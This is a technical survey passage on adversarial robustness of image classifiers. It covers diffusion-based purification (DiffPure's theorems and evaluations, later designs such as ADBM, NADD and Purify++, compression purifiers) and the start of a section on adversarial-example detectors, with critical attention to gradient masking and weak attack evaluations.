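An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a colour value of 100 to 108 on the scale from 0 to 255. On the scale from −1 to 1, these values are −0.216 and −0.153, a difference of 0.063.

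With t* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.1095. This gives α = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896, √α ≈ 0.947 and √(1 − α) ≈ 0.322. The jump shrinks the attacked value to −0.145 and the clean one to −0.204, so the attack now accounts for a difference of 0.059. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322, or about 41 of the 255 levels, which is about five times the eight levels that the attacker added. If the noise drawn is half a standard deviation above zero, the attacked value lands at 0.016, which is about 130 on the original scale.

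The same arithmetic for other diffusion times shows how quickly the image fades:

| t* | Contrast left (√α) | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise relative to an 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 97% | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 5 times |
| 0.15 | 89% | 0.46 | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.96 | 54 times |

Even when the noise is much larger than the attack at each value, the attack can still affect the classifier's output more, because its 3,072 changes are coordinated and the noise is random. The 8/255 attack on the linear classifier described earlier moves its total by 4.8, or 4.6 after the shrinking at t* = 0.1. The noise typically moves the total by only 0.45, since its contributions mostly cancel, so noise alone would not protect this classifier. The reverse process has to remove what remains of the attack pattern along with the noise, as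 something that real photos don't contain.

### The first theorem: clean and adversarial images draw together

Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of adversarial ones. Both go through the same forward process and become pₜ and qₜ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(pₜ(x)/qₜ(x)) over noised clean images, measures how far apart they are. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The theorem states that it can only fall as t grows:

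∂D_KL(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t = −½β(t) · E‖∇log pₜ(x) − ∇log qₜ(x)‖² ≤ 0

The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under the forward process. Nie and colleagues substitute it into the derivative of the divergence and integrate by parts. The shrinking affects both distributions in the same way, so it cancels out. This leaves the negative of the squared difference between the two scores, so the derivative is never positive. The proof assumes smooth distributions that fall off quickly at the extremes.

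The theorem shows that the gap shrinks as t* grows, but not how small it is at a given t*. For one photo and its attacked copy, the divergence after noising is α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)), where δ is the attacker's change. If the attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 photo by the full 8/255, the divergence is about 52 at t* = 0.1, 0.5 at t* = 0.5, and nearly zero at t = 1. If every photo is attacked this way, the divergence between the full distributions of clean and attacked photos is at most this large, and it may be much smaller. But the formula guarantees that the two are nearly indistinguishable only at noise levels that would ruin the photo.

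### The second theorem: staying close to the original

A larger t* brings the two distributions closer together but also destroys more of the image. At t* = 1 the purifier would return a random picture that has nothing to do with the input. Theorem 3.2 limits the distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

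In this formula (where δ is now a probability), ε_a is the attacker's change and γ = ½∫β(s) ds from 0 to t*. C_s is twice the largest length that the score can have, by assumption. C_δ depends on the number of values d in the image and on the chosen confidence:

C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d · log(1/δ)) + 4 · log(1/δ))

Both terms that contain γ grow with t*, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier returns its input unchanged. The bound never falls below ‖ε_a‖, so the theorem cannot show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

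The bound is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 photo at t* = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the noise term alone is about 28 with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, compared with at most 3.5 for the attack. The proof adds the score's contribution to the distance, although in practice the score removes most of the noise. *LoRID* (2024) later gave a lower bound on the error that purification itself introduces.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the actual distances on CIFAR-10. On the same scale, attacked images were about 2.2 from their originals before purification and 7.3 afterwards. That is far below the theoretical limit but more than three times the distance the attack produced. A measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. A purified image may look like the clean one, which Nie and colleagues wrote that it matches, but it is a new picture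 of roughly the same thing. Wang and colleagues likewise found that purifiers seldom restore the original and more often smooth the attacker's changes into a consistent direction.

### Choosing t*

The two theorems imply a trade-off, since adding more noise removes more of the attack but preserves less of the image. The best t* is an intermediate value that only testing can find. *NADD* (2026) uses the term "purification error" for the result of adding too much noise, when the purifier returns an image of a different class.

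In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They set t* to 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 on ImageNet. On CelebA-HQ, where the perturbation budget was twice as large as on CIFAR-10, they used values up to 0.5. Increasing t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the smile classifier's clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6% and raised its robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1%.

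The best t* depends on the attack used to find it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack, and robust accuracy kept rising until about t* = 0.2. The paper also notes that a defender can't properly validate such settings, because the diffusion model never sees adversarial examples in training. Setting t* requires a guess about the coming attack, even though training the purifier does not.

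Liu and Wei propose another reason why more noise helps. They held the purifier's random numbers fixed and sent in many slightly different versions of one photo. The outputs were much closer together than the inputs, with the typical distance from their centre falling from 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker who can move the input only a little can therefore move the output even less. The effect grew with the diffusion time. At t* = 0.01, a small change kept about 55% of its size, and accuracy was 0.1% against an attacker who knew the random numbers. At t* = 0.15, it kept about 20%, and accuracy was 35.3%. This shrinkage predicted robustness better than the distance between distributions did. Purification brought the adversarial images closer to clean ones as a group, in line with Theorem 3.1, but the purifiers that did this best were not consistently the most robust.

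### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 3.1 holds for any adversarial distribution q, but it treats q as given, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses q after studying the purifier. The attacker can search the changes within the budget for the few whose effect survives the noise and steers the reverse process towards another class. The theorem doesn't rule out such changes, because the noise narrows the gap between the clean and adversarial distributions but may leave enough of it to exploit.

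The theorem also compares distributions of images without considering their labels. If an attacker could turn every cat photo into a perfect truck photo and every truck photo into a perfect cat photo, and the two classes were equally common, the adversarial distribution would be identical to the clean one. The divergence would be zero, yet the classifier would get every one of those photos wrong. A small perturbation budget rules out such large changes to the input, but the reverse process makes large changes of its own, and a small perturbation at the start can affect the final image.

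The argument that purified images look like clean data assumes that the score model makes no errors. In practice, it is a neural network trained on noised clean photos, and attackers can exploit its errors as they exploit a classifier's. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on the whole system in effect target the diffusion model, whose outputs then follow an adversarial distribution instead of the clean one.

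Nie and colleagues had found attacks on the diffusion model alone to be weak. When they maximised the pixel distance between its input and output, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, compared with 75.9% when they used the same method to attack the diffusion model and classifier together. But an output can be far from the input in pixel distance and still show the same kind of object. An attack that includes the classifier's loss can steer the output towards a wrong class.

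### How Nie and colleagues tested it

Nie and colleagues wanted gradients through the whole process instead of BPDA's approximation, so that they could run AutoAttack and compare DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers. Ordinary gradient computation stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows with the number of reverse steps. They used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation from time 0 back up to t*. Solving it recomputes the intermediate images along with the gradient, so memory use stays constant. On a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, the error shrank as the steps got shorter. On photos the gradients proved too inaccurate, and Lee and Kim later measured a robust accuracy of 46.84%, compared with 70.64% in the original test.

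Nie and colleagues ran two versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower score. The version for random defences used EOT with 20 runs per step, although accuracy stopped falling at five runs in trials against ℓ∞ attacks. The standard version is meant for deterministic models, but it was occasionally the stronger attack.

The DiffPure paper measured robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 test images because each attack step needed 50 to 150 runs of the score model. Clean accuracy comes from the full test set. The sample gives a standard error of about two percentage points. It also seems slightly easier than the full set, since ten of the eleven adversarially trained networks in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ comparison scored higher on it, by up to three points. Most of the baselines were tested on the same sample, so the comparison with them is fair, but the absolute figures may be a little high.

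### Results against the adversarially trained classifiers of 2022

The baselines came mainly from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra training data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test | Classifier | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% / 70.64% | 87.50% / 65.24% |
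| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% / 78.58% | 91.79% / 78.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68% / 80.60% | 92.41% / 80.86% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% / 40.93% | 64.02% / 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% / 44.39% | 68.46% / 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% / 43.18% | 66.50% / 35.50% |

DiffPure led under ℓ∞ attacks by three to eight points and roughly tied under ℓ2 attacks. The largest lead was on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Adversarial training recipes written for convolutional networks did not work as well on transformers, whereas a purifier works with either kind. But the leads in the table are not reliable, because the attacks were not equally strong. AutoAttack used exact gradients against the adversarially trained networks but only the adjoint method's approximations against DiffPure.

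Attacks that didn't account for the purifier hardly worked. Nie and colleagues built adversarial examples against the CIFAR-10 classifier alone. These reduced its accuracy to zero, but with DiffPure in front, accuracy was 89.6%, about the same as on clean images. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, accuracy with DiffPure was 85.4%. Nie and colleagues took this as direct evidence that gradient masking did not explain DiffPure's scores. The inference is weak because the result shows only that the white-box attack was stronger than one particular black-box attack, and a stronger white-box attack could still exist.

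They also ran BPDA with EOT to compare DiffPure with older purifiers. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40%, compared with 70.01% for Yoon's method. DiffPure scored higher here than under AutoAttack (70.64%) because BPDA treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, which is a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers alter the structure of clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged.

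### Attacks that nobody trained for

Nie and colleagues tested whether a purifier avoids adversarial training's weakness against unfamiliar kinds of attack. They ran three attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50: an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. DiffPure used t* = 0.125 for all three. The figures for the other defences come from the papers that introduced or tested them.

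| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Perceptual adversarial training tries to defend against unforeseen attacks by training on changes that are small according to a model of human vision. It protects more evenly across attacks than the other trained networks, but its clean accuracy is lower. DiffPure had the highest score in every column, though against StAdv it was only about one point ahead of the network trained on that attack. Its scores come from attacks that used the same adjoint gradients as before, so they are probably too high. The other rows still support the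 case for purifiers, because they show how badly adversarial training can fail on a type of change it did not cover.

### How much of the protection comes from randomness

Nie and colleagues also replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic version. Clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness in the reverse process matters greatly for robustness.

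Later tests make the difference look much smaller. *ADBM* (2024) reports that, under an attack with full gradients and many EOT samples, the random version scored 45.83% and the deterministic one 41.21%. The random version's score was about 25 points lower than in the original test, while the deterministic version's had hardly changed. The set-ups were not identical, but the pattern suggests that most of the original gap arose because the original attack was much less effective against the random process than against the deterministic one.

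Randomness still has some real effect, and not only in the reverse process. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. When the attacker knew only the noise from the forward jump, a purifier with a random reverse process kept much of its robustness, but one with a deterministic reverse process lost nearly all of it. The fully random purifier lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of numbers. If the forward noise were enough to remove the attack, as Theorem 3.1 might lead one to expect, knowing that noise should not have helped the attacker so much.

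Liu and Wei measured the same effect. With fresh random numbers for each run, their diffusion purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when PGD used EOT. With the same fixed numbers in attack and test, accuracy was 23.7%. They count only the 23.7% as real robustness and call the rest gradient masking. That is a strict standard, since a deployed system can draw new random numbers for every input and an attacker can't normally predict them. How much this randomness should count as a defense depends on whether the attacker can try repeatedly, because one unlucky draw may be enough for an attack to succeed.

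Two further experiments tested ways to strengthen the protection. Choosing t* at random between 0.085 and 0.115 gave 72.1% instead of 70.6%, a difference within the variation between runs, and a wider range gave 69.2%. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than either defence alone. With their stronger attack, Lee and Kim found that adding a purifier lowered accuracy. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.0% without a purifier, 58.2% with a purifier at t* = 0.1 and 53.0% at t* = 0.2. A classifier that already resists small changes may gain little from having them removed, and it must still classify images correctly after the larger changes that purification makes.

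### Time and colour

Nie and colleagues name two main limitations. One is that the method is too slow for real-time use. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, classifying a single CIFAR-10 photo took 0.055 seconds without the purifier and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet photo at t* = 0.15 took 17 seconds. The time grows in proportion to t*, so adding more noise slows classification as well as lowering clean accuracy.

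The other limitation is that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which leaves DiffPure unable to defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours.

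## Changing the purifier's design: guidance, training, noise and speed

DiffPure uses a ready-made image generator unchanged. Later designs change how the reverse process uses the input, what the model learns, how much noise is added and how many steps it takes to remove it. Papers on these designs often report large gains, but many of the attacks they used were weak. *ADBM* provides the best common comparison, because it tests several purifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same strong attack. The attack uses 200 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 and averages exact gradients over 20 runs at every step. DiffPure, shortened to five reverse steps, keeps 42.2% accuracy under this attack, give or take two points.

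### Guidance towards the input

After the jump to t*, DiffPure makes no further use of the input. If the noise has hidden the detail that separates a cat from a dog, the model has to guess. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, keep using the input as a guide. Their purifier, GDMP, works like this:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the input.
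2. At each reverse step, let the diffusion model propose a slightly cleaner image.
3. Noise the original input to the same level and measure its distance D from the current image.
4. Shift the proposal by −sσ²∇D, which moves it towards the noised input. Here s sets the strength of the guidance and σ² is the variance of the step.
5. Once the noise is gone, repeat the whole procedure on the result.

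Several runs with moderate noise removed attacks better than one run with heavy noise, but each run also moved the image further from the original, and accuracy eventually fell. Guidance is meant to limit this drift.

GDMP reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.94% on ImageNet under PGD. But according to *NADD*, that evaluation masked the diffusion model's gradients, which a white-box attacker would have. With exact gradients, GDMP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 22.1%, about half of DiffPure's. Lee and Kim found GDMP most robust with the guidance switched off.

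### How guidance gives the attacker a second route

Guidance can add the attacker's change, δ, to the image being purified. If D is the squared distance, its gradient is 2(xₜ − x_adv,ₜ), and the noised input x_adv,ₜ contains √α(x + δ), where x is the clean image. Each guided step therefore adds a little of δ. In DiffPure, δ enters only through the starting image, and the entire reverse process then acts on it. In GDMP, guidance also adds δ at every step, including the late ones, when little noise is left to cover it.

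Small pulls towards the input add up over many steps. If each step closed 2% of the remaining gap, 36 steps would close 52% of the original gap, ignoring whatever the model removes in between. Wang, Lyu and colleagues warn that too strong a guidance scale preserves the perturbation. They treat this as a tuning problem, but a white-box attacker can optimise against whatever scale the defender picks.

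The purifier in *NADD* also steers towards the input but stops steering before the last step. In an experiment where the steering continued to the last step, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's pattern. Stopping earlier restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

Song and Lai (2023) tried to block both routes with *MimicDiffusion*. Their reverse process starts from pure noise, so the input enters only as guidance. They measure distance in ℓ1, the sum of absolute differences, whose gradient depends only on the sign of each difference. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the clean photo and 108 after the attack. If the current estimate is 150, guidance from either photo lowers it equally, so the attack has no effect. If the estimate is 104, guidance from the clean photo would lower it, but guidance from the attacked photo raises it.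 Song and Lai therefore guide only the middle of the reverse process. They also add a second guidance term that compares enlarged copies of the images, because they expect enlargement to increase the differences.

They report average robust accuracies of 92.67% on CIFAR-10 and 61.53% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 figure is suspicious because it is about as high as other purifiers score on clean images. This purifier's output depends on the input only through signs, and a sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so the purifier masks its gradients just as one that rounds colour values does. A fair test would use BPDA with a smooth function in place of the sign function.

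Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, still defend guidance. They attribute Lee and Kim's result to guided and unguided purifiers working best at different settings. Their purifier, DiffAP, applies guidance to the model's current estimate of the clean image at every second step, and replaces all the remaining noise with fresh noise each time. They report beating earlier purifiers by more than 20 points with a tenth of the steps. But they also found that guidance with a deterministic reverse process was less robust than no guidance. Guidance seems to need a good deal of fresh noise to offset the weakness it introduces.

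### Training on adversarial examples

DiffPure's diffusion model has never seen an attacked image. ADBM, short for adversarial diffusion bridge model, learns a path from noised adversarial images to clean ones. For a clean photo x, an attack δ and noise ε, the training image at time t is

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε + c · δ, where c = α\*(1 − α) / (√α · (1 − α\*))

and α\* is the value of α at t\*. With t\* = 0.1, c is 0.95 at the start of the reverse process, 0.26 halfway and zero at the end, so the attack fades out along the path. ADBM's designers derived this schedule so that the reverse steps don't require knowing δ, which the purifier never sees separately. The network learns to predict the noise and the attack together by minimising

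‖ε + (c/√(1 − α)) · δ − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary training objective for a diffusion model, so the designers could fine-tune an existing model. This took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the model's original training.

The attacks for training come from the classifier that ADBM is to protect:

1. Draw a labelled photo, a time t and noise ε, and keep t and ε fixed for this round.
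2. Estimate the clean image from xₜ in a single denoising step and pass the estimate to the classifier.
3. Adjust δ with three PGD steps, within 8/255, to raise the classifier's loss.
4. Update the diffusion model, leaving the classifier alone.

Under the common attack, *ADBM* reports 47.7% robust accuracy and 91.9% clean accuracy, compared with 42.2% and 92.5% for DiffPure. With more noise (t\* = 0.13), plain DiffPure reached a similar robust accuracy of 47.9%, but its clean accuracy fell to 89.8%. ADBM's advantage can therefore be read as 5.5 points of robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy, or 2.1 points of clean accuracy at similar robust accuracy.

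Unlike DiffPure, ADBM needs attacks, labels and a classifier for training. Even so, its benefits extended beyond the attacks and classifier used in training. Although ADBM trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat DiffPure by five points under ℓ1 attacks and by 2.5 under ℓ2 attacks. A purifier trained with one classifier was also tested in front of two others. With a smaller convolutional network, average robust accuracy over the three kinds of attack was 52.9%, against 53.1% for a purifier trained with that network. With a vision transformer, it was 43.2% against 45.1%, still ahead of DiffPure's 39.5%. However, all these attacks make bounded changes to pixel values, so the results don't show how ADBM would cope with StAdv, which moves pixels.

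Adversarial training was still far stronger against the type of attack used in training. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 70.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 8.5% under ℓ1 and 29.0% under ℓ2.

The ADBM paper also proves that if the training loss falls to zero, a single denoising step recovers the clean image exactly. In practice the loss can't reach zero, because no network can recover the exact noise and attack from a noisy image.

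### Varying the amount of noise

Unattacked images gain nothing from extra noise. In *ADBM*'s tests, adding more noise by raising t\* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. A purifier that added heavy noise only to attacked images would avoid much of that loss.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes SSNI, which chooses t\* for each image from the length of its score. Clean images tend to have shorter scores than attacked ones, so SSNI adds more noise to images with longer scores. Divide and Conquer, a purifier presented at CVPR 2025, varies the noise within an image, adding more to the pixels the classifier relies on most.

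In both designs, the amount of noise depends partly on the input, which the attacker partly controls. Against SSNI, an attacker can look for a change that fools the classifier and keeps the score vector short. A test therefore has to include the calculation of the noise level in the attack. It also needs good gradients, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues list both purifiers among those for which computing exact gradients is prone to run out of memory.

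NADD, from January 2026, adds far more noise to every image. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16, roughly 50 times DiffPure's level relative to the image. Since hardly any of the photo is visible at that point, NADD steers the reverse process back towards the input:

next image = (1 − w) · (the model's own step) + w · (x + u)

Here x is the input and u is a small random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1. The offset is meant to keep the result near the input without copying it exactly, a requirement the designers call the ring proximity condition. When the noise level falls to 0.585, the steering stops and the diffusion model finishes without it.

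The heavy initial noise matters less than its size suggests. With the published settings, w stays above 0.85 throughout the steering, so each step replaces at least 85% of the current image with a near copy of the input. Two such steps reduce noise of 16 to less than 0.4. Most of the cleaning must therefore happen after the steering stops. This would explain why initial noise barely affected clean accuracy and why steering to the end left almost no robustness. It doesn't explain why robust accuracy kept improving as the initial noise increased to 16.

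On CIFAR-10, *NADD* reports 90.2% clean accuracy and 59.5% under PGD with EOT and exact gradients, well above ADBM. On ImageNet, it claims a record 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. AutoAttack is a weak test of a random purifier because randomness can disturb its automatic choice of step size. In *ADBM*'s tests, DiffPure scored 62.7% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with exact gradients. NADD's ImageNet figure is therefore probably too high. *NADD* leaves attacks tailored to its correction steps for future work.

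### Fewer steps

A purifier starts from a recognisable photo, so it has less to do than a generator and may need fewer steps. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, tested this on CIFAR-10 using a simple solver. Cutting the process from 100 steps to 25 made generated images much worse. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much they differ from real photos, rose from 4.2 to 22.4, while robust accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%.

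Purify++, by Zhang, Luo and Zhang, takes about 20 steps with Heun's method, which normally runs the network twice per step to follow the denoising path more accurately. It uses a newer diffusion model, EDM, that adds noise without shrinking the image, so different photos stay distinguishable for longer. They also tuned the randomness of the reverse process. On MNIST, three quarters of the usual randomness gave 93.4% robust accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the full amount and 90.5% for none. In the *ADBM* retest on CIFAR-10, Purify++ scored 43.8%, too close to DiffPure's 42.2% to count as an improvement.

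One step may be enough. With a deterministic sampler called DDIM, the purifier can go directly from the noisy image to an estimate of the clean one:

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − α) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √α

*ADBM* reports that cutting DiffPure from 100 of these steps to one lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.8% and left robust accuracy at about 41%. Cutting steps doesn't work with the usual random sampler, where clean accuracy dropped to 68.8% with five steps and 17.6% with one. A single DDIM step adds 46% to the computation of a large CIFAR-10 classifier.

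Another way to purify in one step is distillation, which trains a new network to produce in one pass what a diffusion model produces in many. Consistency models, for example, learn to map any point on the path from noise to image directly to the final image. The NADD paper suggests them as a next step for purifiers. Distillation helps most when generation starts from pure noise, where one ordinary denoising step gives only a blur. At the lower noise levels purifiers use, a distilled network would have to outperform a plain DDIM step, which needs no extra training, to be worthwhile.

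Purifiers that take fewer steps also need less compute to test properly. The strong attack in *ADBM* runs the diffusion network 400,000 times per image when the purifier takes 100 steps, and 20,000 times when it takes five.

Published running times depend heavily on hardware. DiffPure took 17 seconds to purify an ImageNet photo on a V100 processor. *NADD* reports that on a newer H100, DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds with 100 steps and NADD takes 1.08 seconds with 29. The paper's main claim of a 47-fold speed-up is relative to a purifier by Lee and Kim, which runs the diffusion process eight times and takes 46.98 seconds. NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure.

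### Image compression as a purifier

Lossy compression discards detail that people hardly notice, which may include an attacker's pattern. JPEG was an early defense of this kind, but it failed once attackers replaced its rounding with a differentiable version. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested newer methods in which one network encodes the image and another rebuilds it. Designers can train these networks for low distortion, so that the output stays close to the original, or for realism, so that the outputs as a group look like natural photos. If compression removes the texture of some leaves, a model trained for realism will generate a plausible replacement.

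Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the comparison can hold the rest of the design fixed. Two others, Hyperprior and HiFiC, form a similar pair of low and high realism. For each model Räber and colleagues report the most effective of their attacks, which included PGD with true gradients and a version of BPDA that trains a second network to imitate the compressor. MRIC faced PGD only. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

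| Compression model | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |

More realistic outputs improved robustness in every comparison. Räber and colleagues checked for gradient masking and concluded that it was not the cause. They suggest that invented detail covers the attack and that realistic outputs stay close to the images the classifier was trained on. But most of the attacks used only ten PGD steps, and longer ones might narrow the gap in robustness. The explanation also fits diffusion purifiers poorly. A single DDIM step was just as robust as 100, even though it returns an average of the possible clean photos, which is blurrier than the output of a full reverse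 process.

### Repairing an image by masked reconstruction

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a masked autoencoder, a model that divides an image into patches, hides some of them and predicts the hidden ones from the rest. Dou and colleagues noticed that these predictions get much worse when the image contains an attack, even one that people can't see. The attack disturbs the network's attention, the weights that determine which visible patches it uses to fill in a hidden one.

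Their purifier adjusts the image until the predictions improve. It is PGD turned round, with small steps that lower the reconstruction loss:

x ← Clip(x − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x)))

The clipping keeps the total change small. One version uses an ordinary masked autoencoder, and another uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with hidden patches. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned both with the classifier's loss, which makes them somewhat less independent of the classifier, as with ADBM.

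On CIFAR-10, under 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT runs, the MaskDiT version scored 50.6%, and 62.1% after fine-tuning. The tests used exact gradients, but the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the derivative of one repair step is the identity, as if the step had changed nothing. The gradients therefore don't capture how the repair responds to a change in the image. An attack that uses a smooth substitute for the sign might succeed more often, so both figures need further testing.

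AMRM-Pure isn't consistently faster than DiffPure. On an A40 processor, DiffPure took 12.4 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 photos, and the fine-tuned MaskDiT version of AMRM-Pure took 29.7. For 32 ImageNet photos, DiffPure took 81.5 seconds and the MaskDiT version took 62.5. The fine-tuned masked autoencoder took 27.4 seconds on ImageNet but was much less robust on CIFAR-10, at 45.2%.

### The reported figures together

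All rows are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except the two marked ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255. "Strong PGD" means 200 steps with 20 EOT runs per step.

| Method | Change | Clean | Robust | Attack and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, five steps | Shorter sampling | 92.5% | 42.2% | Strong PGD, exact (*ADBM*) |
| DiffPure, one step | Shorter sampling | 92.3% | 43.0% | Strong PGD, exact (*ADBM*) |
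| GDMP | Guidance, repeated runs | 93.2% | 22.1% | Strong PGD, exact (*ADBM*) |
| Purify++ | New model, tuned randomness | 92.2% | 43.8% | Strong PGD, exact (*ADBM*) |
| ADBM | Training on attacks | 91.9% | 47.7% | Strong PGD, exact (*ADBM*) |
| NADD | Heavy noise, steering | 90.2% | 59.5% | Strong PGD, exact |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | Masked reconstruction | 92.0% | 50.6% | Strong PGD, exact but blind to the repair |
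| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | The same, with classifier loss | 93.1% | 62.1% | Strong PGD, exact but blind to the repair |
| GDMP, original test | Guidance, repeated runs | – | 90.1% | PGD, purifier's gradients masked |
| MimicDiffusion | Guidance from pure noise | – | 92.7% | AutoAttack, gradients blocked by signs |
| NADD, ImageNet | Heavy noise, steering | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack with EOT, exact |
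| CRDR, ImageNet | Realistic compression | – | 34.5% | Best of several, mostly ten steps |

Only the five rows from *ADBM* share a classifier and a test set-up, and even among these, differences of two points mean little. The designers of NADD and AMRM-Pure tested them against nominally the same attack, but with a smaller classifier. Their leads over ADBM are large enough to take seriously but still need an independent retest. The original GDMP figure and the MimicDiffusion figure can't be ranked against any other row, because the attacks lacked usable gradients through the purifier. The two ImageNet rows can't be ranked against each other, because AutoAttack and a short PGD attack can miss different weaknesses.

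## Building a detector and testing it

Detection seems easier than purification, because a detector only has to decide whether the classifier should answer, without repairing the input. Early detectors did well in their designers' tests, but attackers who took the detector into account got past them.

Most designers follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a signal, a number that should differ between clean and adversarial inputs.
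2. Fit the detector. Some signals need only clean images for this, while others need adversarial examples as well.
3. Set a threshold. Compute the signal for clean images that the detector hasn't seen, and choose a cut-off that wrongly flags only a small share of them, such as 5%.
4. Decide what rejection means. The system can refuse the input, send it to a person or pass it to a slower and more careful model.

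### A second classifier as the signal

Metzen and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. It takes its input from inside the classifier, for instance the output of an early block of layers. The training set contains each clean image and an adversarial copy, labeled as clean or adversarial, and the network learns to output the probability that an image is adversarial.

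Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt this detector for CIFAR-10. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. They then used their own stronger attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong class. The best detector they could train caught 81% of these examples and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. A detector's results against weak attacks therefore don't reliably predict its results against strong ones.

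### Density of internal features

Feinman and colleagues (2017) looked for images whose internal features are unusual for the class that the classifier assigns. If h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and t is the assigned class, the density is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images s in X_t, the set of training images of class t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The detector flags x if K(x) falls below a threshold. The last hidden layer is a natural choice because its features reflect what an image shows more than the exact pixel values do.

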